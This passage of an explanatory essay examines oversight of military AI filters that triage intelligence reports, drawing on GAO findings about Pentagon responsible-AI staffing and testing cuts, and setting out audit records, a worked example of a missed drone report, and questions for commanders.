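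Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a summary of GAO's findings, reports that the division had filled only three of its ten authorized positions by February 2026. CDAO officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during the reorganization. A council meant to coordinate the work across the Department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and it still has no charter. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were unfinished.

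GAO also asked ten parts of the Department about one AI tool each, and EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports the answers. Four respondents said that no requirement for their tool matched the Department's tenets for responsible AI, and four had not identified any operational risks. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the tool's output, which is how a unit would notice drift in a filter. But seven expected continuous monitoring, and nine had set up or begun to set up an oversight body. GAO warned that ten tools out of at least 378 can't show how common these problems are.

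The Department agreed by email to give the council a charter and to address the division's staffing. GAO still lists both recommendations as open.

The Pentagon's independent testing office has also shrunk. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that in May 2025 Hegseth ordered a cut from 126 authorized civilian positions to 30. The number rose to 45 by September. The office's oversight list fell from 265 programs to 173 in a year, partly because some had finished testing or ended. In his memo, Hegseth projected savings of $300 million a year and said the changes would make the forces more lethal, ready and efficient. GAO warned that weapons could reach troops with undocumented faults, but did not report a confirmed case.

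These cuts probably affect triage only indirectly, because the office concentrates on major programs and was never likely to cover a filter that a brigade builds for itself. But the office also closed its directorate for emerging technologies, so a unit that wants expert help with a test has fewer people to ask. The unit itself will have to do most of the checking.

### The case for lighter review

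The argument for speed is stronger for a filter than for a weapon because a filter doesn't fire at anyone. The reports it hides also stay in storage, so a unit can sometimes recover from the filter's mistakes. Emil Michael, who oversees the Department's AI work, told GovCIO Media in *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* that "speed defines victory in the AI era." Quick updates also help when an armed group changes its methods.

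Waiting for a filter to be approved also means missing relevant reports. In the earlier comparison, an analyst who chose well by sender and subject line found 16 relevant reports in a week, while one with the poorer filter found 30. Over a six-month wait, the unit would find 14 fewer relevant reports a week, or 364 in all, than it would have with even this mediocre filter.

By the same figures, though, a short test is worthwhile. Suppose two weeks of testing reveals why the poorer filter misses so much, and fixing the fault raises the weekly number of relevant reports from 30 to 50. The delay loses the unit 28 relevant reports, but the better filter makes up for them in a week and a half. The unit can avoid that loss by using the filter during the test to rank reports without hiding any.

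Hegseth has defended faster purchasing by saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." But an untested filter also increases operational risk, because any fault the test would have found continues to hide reports while the unit uses it. Lighter review is therefore reasonable if it removes months of waiting for signatures but keeps the audit.

### Records that explain why nobody saw a report

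An inspector who arrives months later needs to know what the filter did at the time. The unit should save the following records automatically wherever it can.

| Record | What it should contain |
|---|---|
| Incoming report | Text as received, source and time of arrival |
| Filter version | A working copy of the model, with any instructions and settings |
| Criteria | The requirement, the written rules, their owner and their dates |
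| Cut-off | The value, who set it, when and why |
| Result for each report | Score, position in the list, any rule that overrode the score, and who opened the report |
| Feedback | Each mark and its reason, who made it and when |
| Audits | Sample size, method, auditor and result, including failed audits |
| Changes | What changed, the test of old against new, and who approved it |

Suppose headquarters learns in June that an armed group has been moving explosives by drone, and a patrol leader points out that his May 4 report described a delivery. If the system has no entry for the report, the report never arrived, and the inspector should check the data feed. If the report scored above the cut-off but nobody opened it, analysts ran out of time. If someone opened it and marked it "off topic," the inspector should check the criteria and talk to the analyst.

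In this case, the record shows a probability of 0.7%, below the 1% cut-off, and that nobody overrode the filter or read the report. The inspector loads the version that was running on May 4 and finds that two ordinary words, "package" and "field," lowered the score, while "drone," the important word, had no weight to offset them because the filter had never learned it. Without "field," the report would have scored 1.3%, and without "package," 1.6%, so the filter would have shown it in either case.

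The change log shows that retraining lowered the weight of "package" again a week later, too late to affect the report of May 4. The cut-off record includes the name of the officer who chose 1% and the reason for the choice, which was that a miss was as bad as 200 wasted minutes. The inspector can then ask whether that figure was right for explosives.

Without the old version of the filter, the inspector could easily conclude, wrongly, that the filter had shown the report and an analyst had ignored it. By June the unit may have trained the filter on dozens of drone reports, and the current version might give the same text a probability of 60%.

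A language model's score doesn't break down into a weight for each word. The unit has to save the original output because a second run may give a different answer.

The records need little storage. At 3,000 reports a week, the filter produces 156,000 results a year, which would take up about 156 megabytes at one kilobyte each. The larger burden is the time people spend recording their reasons.

### What gets in the way

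Classification limits who can inspect the records. A log of scores is at least as sensitive as the reports, since it reveals what a command is looking for and what it ignores. The auditor may also be barred from reading some reports. If the sample leaves those out, the measured recall doesn't cover them, so someone with the right access should sample them separately. Classification can also limit which tools are available. A Marine Corps respondent told GAO that the Department's responsible AI tools weren't available on classified systems, where many triage filters would run.

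A contractor may own the model, and an Air Force respondent told GAO that companies' proprietary models revealed too little about their data and algorithms. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 purchases at four agencies, including the Defense Department, and found that the agencies weren't systematically recording what they had learned, for example about contract terms on data rights and testing. All four agreed to start recording these lessons.

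Government-run tools can lack records as well. The Department of Homeland Security uses software to detect personal information, a task fairly close to sorting reports. According to a GAO summary reposted by OrangeSlices AI, the department had fully followed only four of 11 key practices and hadn't documented where the data used to develop the tool came from.

Units can cite NSPM-11 in negotiations, because it requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially change a system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. A contract could therefore require notice of every new version, and should also keep old versions available for an agreed period. If the company refuses to let the unit inspect the model, the unit can still log each report it sends and each score it gets back.

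Military staff also change jobs often. If postings last two years and start at different times, about three-quarters of the people who worked on a filter will have left 18 months later. The note about the school in Minab was seven years old at the time of the strike. GAO has asked the Department for a timeline for fully defining and identifying its AI workforce, and a unit will find it harder to replace a filter's engineer if nobody has listed who is qualified. Naming a successor for each role and writing down the reason for each cut-off would help, since both can still be in place after a hurried handover.

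Detailed records can make analysts' feedback less accurate. Analysts who know that an inquiry could trace every mark to them may click "useful" on everything to be safe, and the filter would learn from those marks. The unit can reduce this risk by limiting who sees the names and by not using the marks to rate analysts' performance.

### Questions before the filter hides anything

A commander should have answers to these questions, with the evidence behind them, before approving a cut-off. Until then, the filter can rank reports without hiding any.

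1. Which requirement does the filter serve, and who owns the written criteria?
2. What share of relevant reports does it find, how many discarded reports did someone read to establish that, and how low could the true figure be?
3. Which sources, languages and kinds of event has nobody tested?
4. Did it show every planted warning of an attack?
5. Do analysts find more relevant reports with it than without it in the same number of hours?
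6. Who chose the cut-off, and how many minutes of reading does it treat as equal to one missed report?
7. Who reads a sample of the discarded reports each week, and what result would make the unit stop hiding reports?
8. Can the unit return to the previous version today, and does it have a plan for sorting reports by hand?
9. If the commander picks a discarded report from last month, can the staff explain within an hour why nobody saw it?
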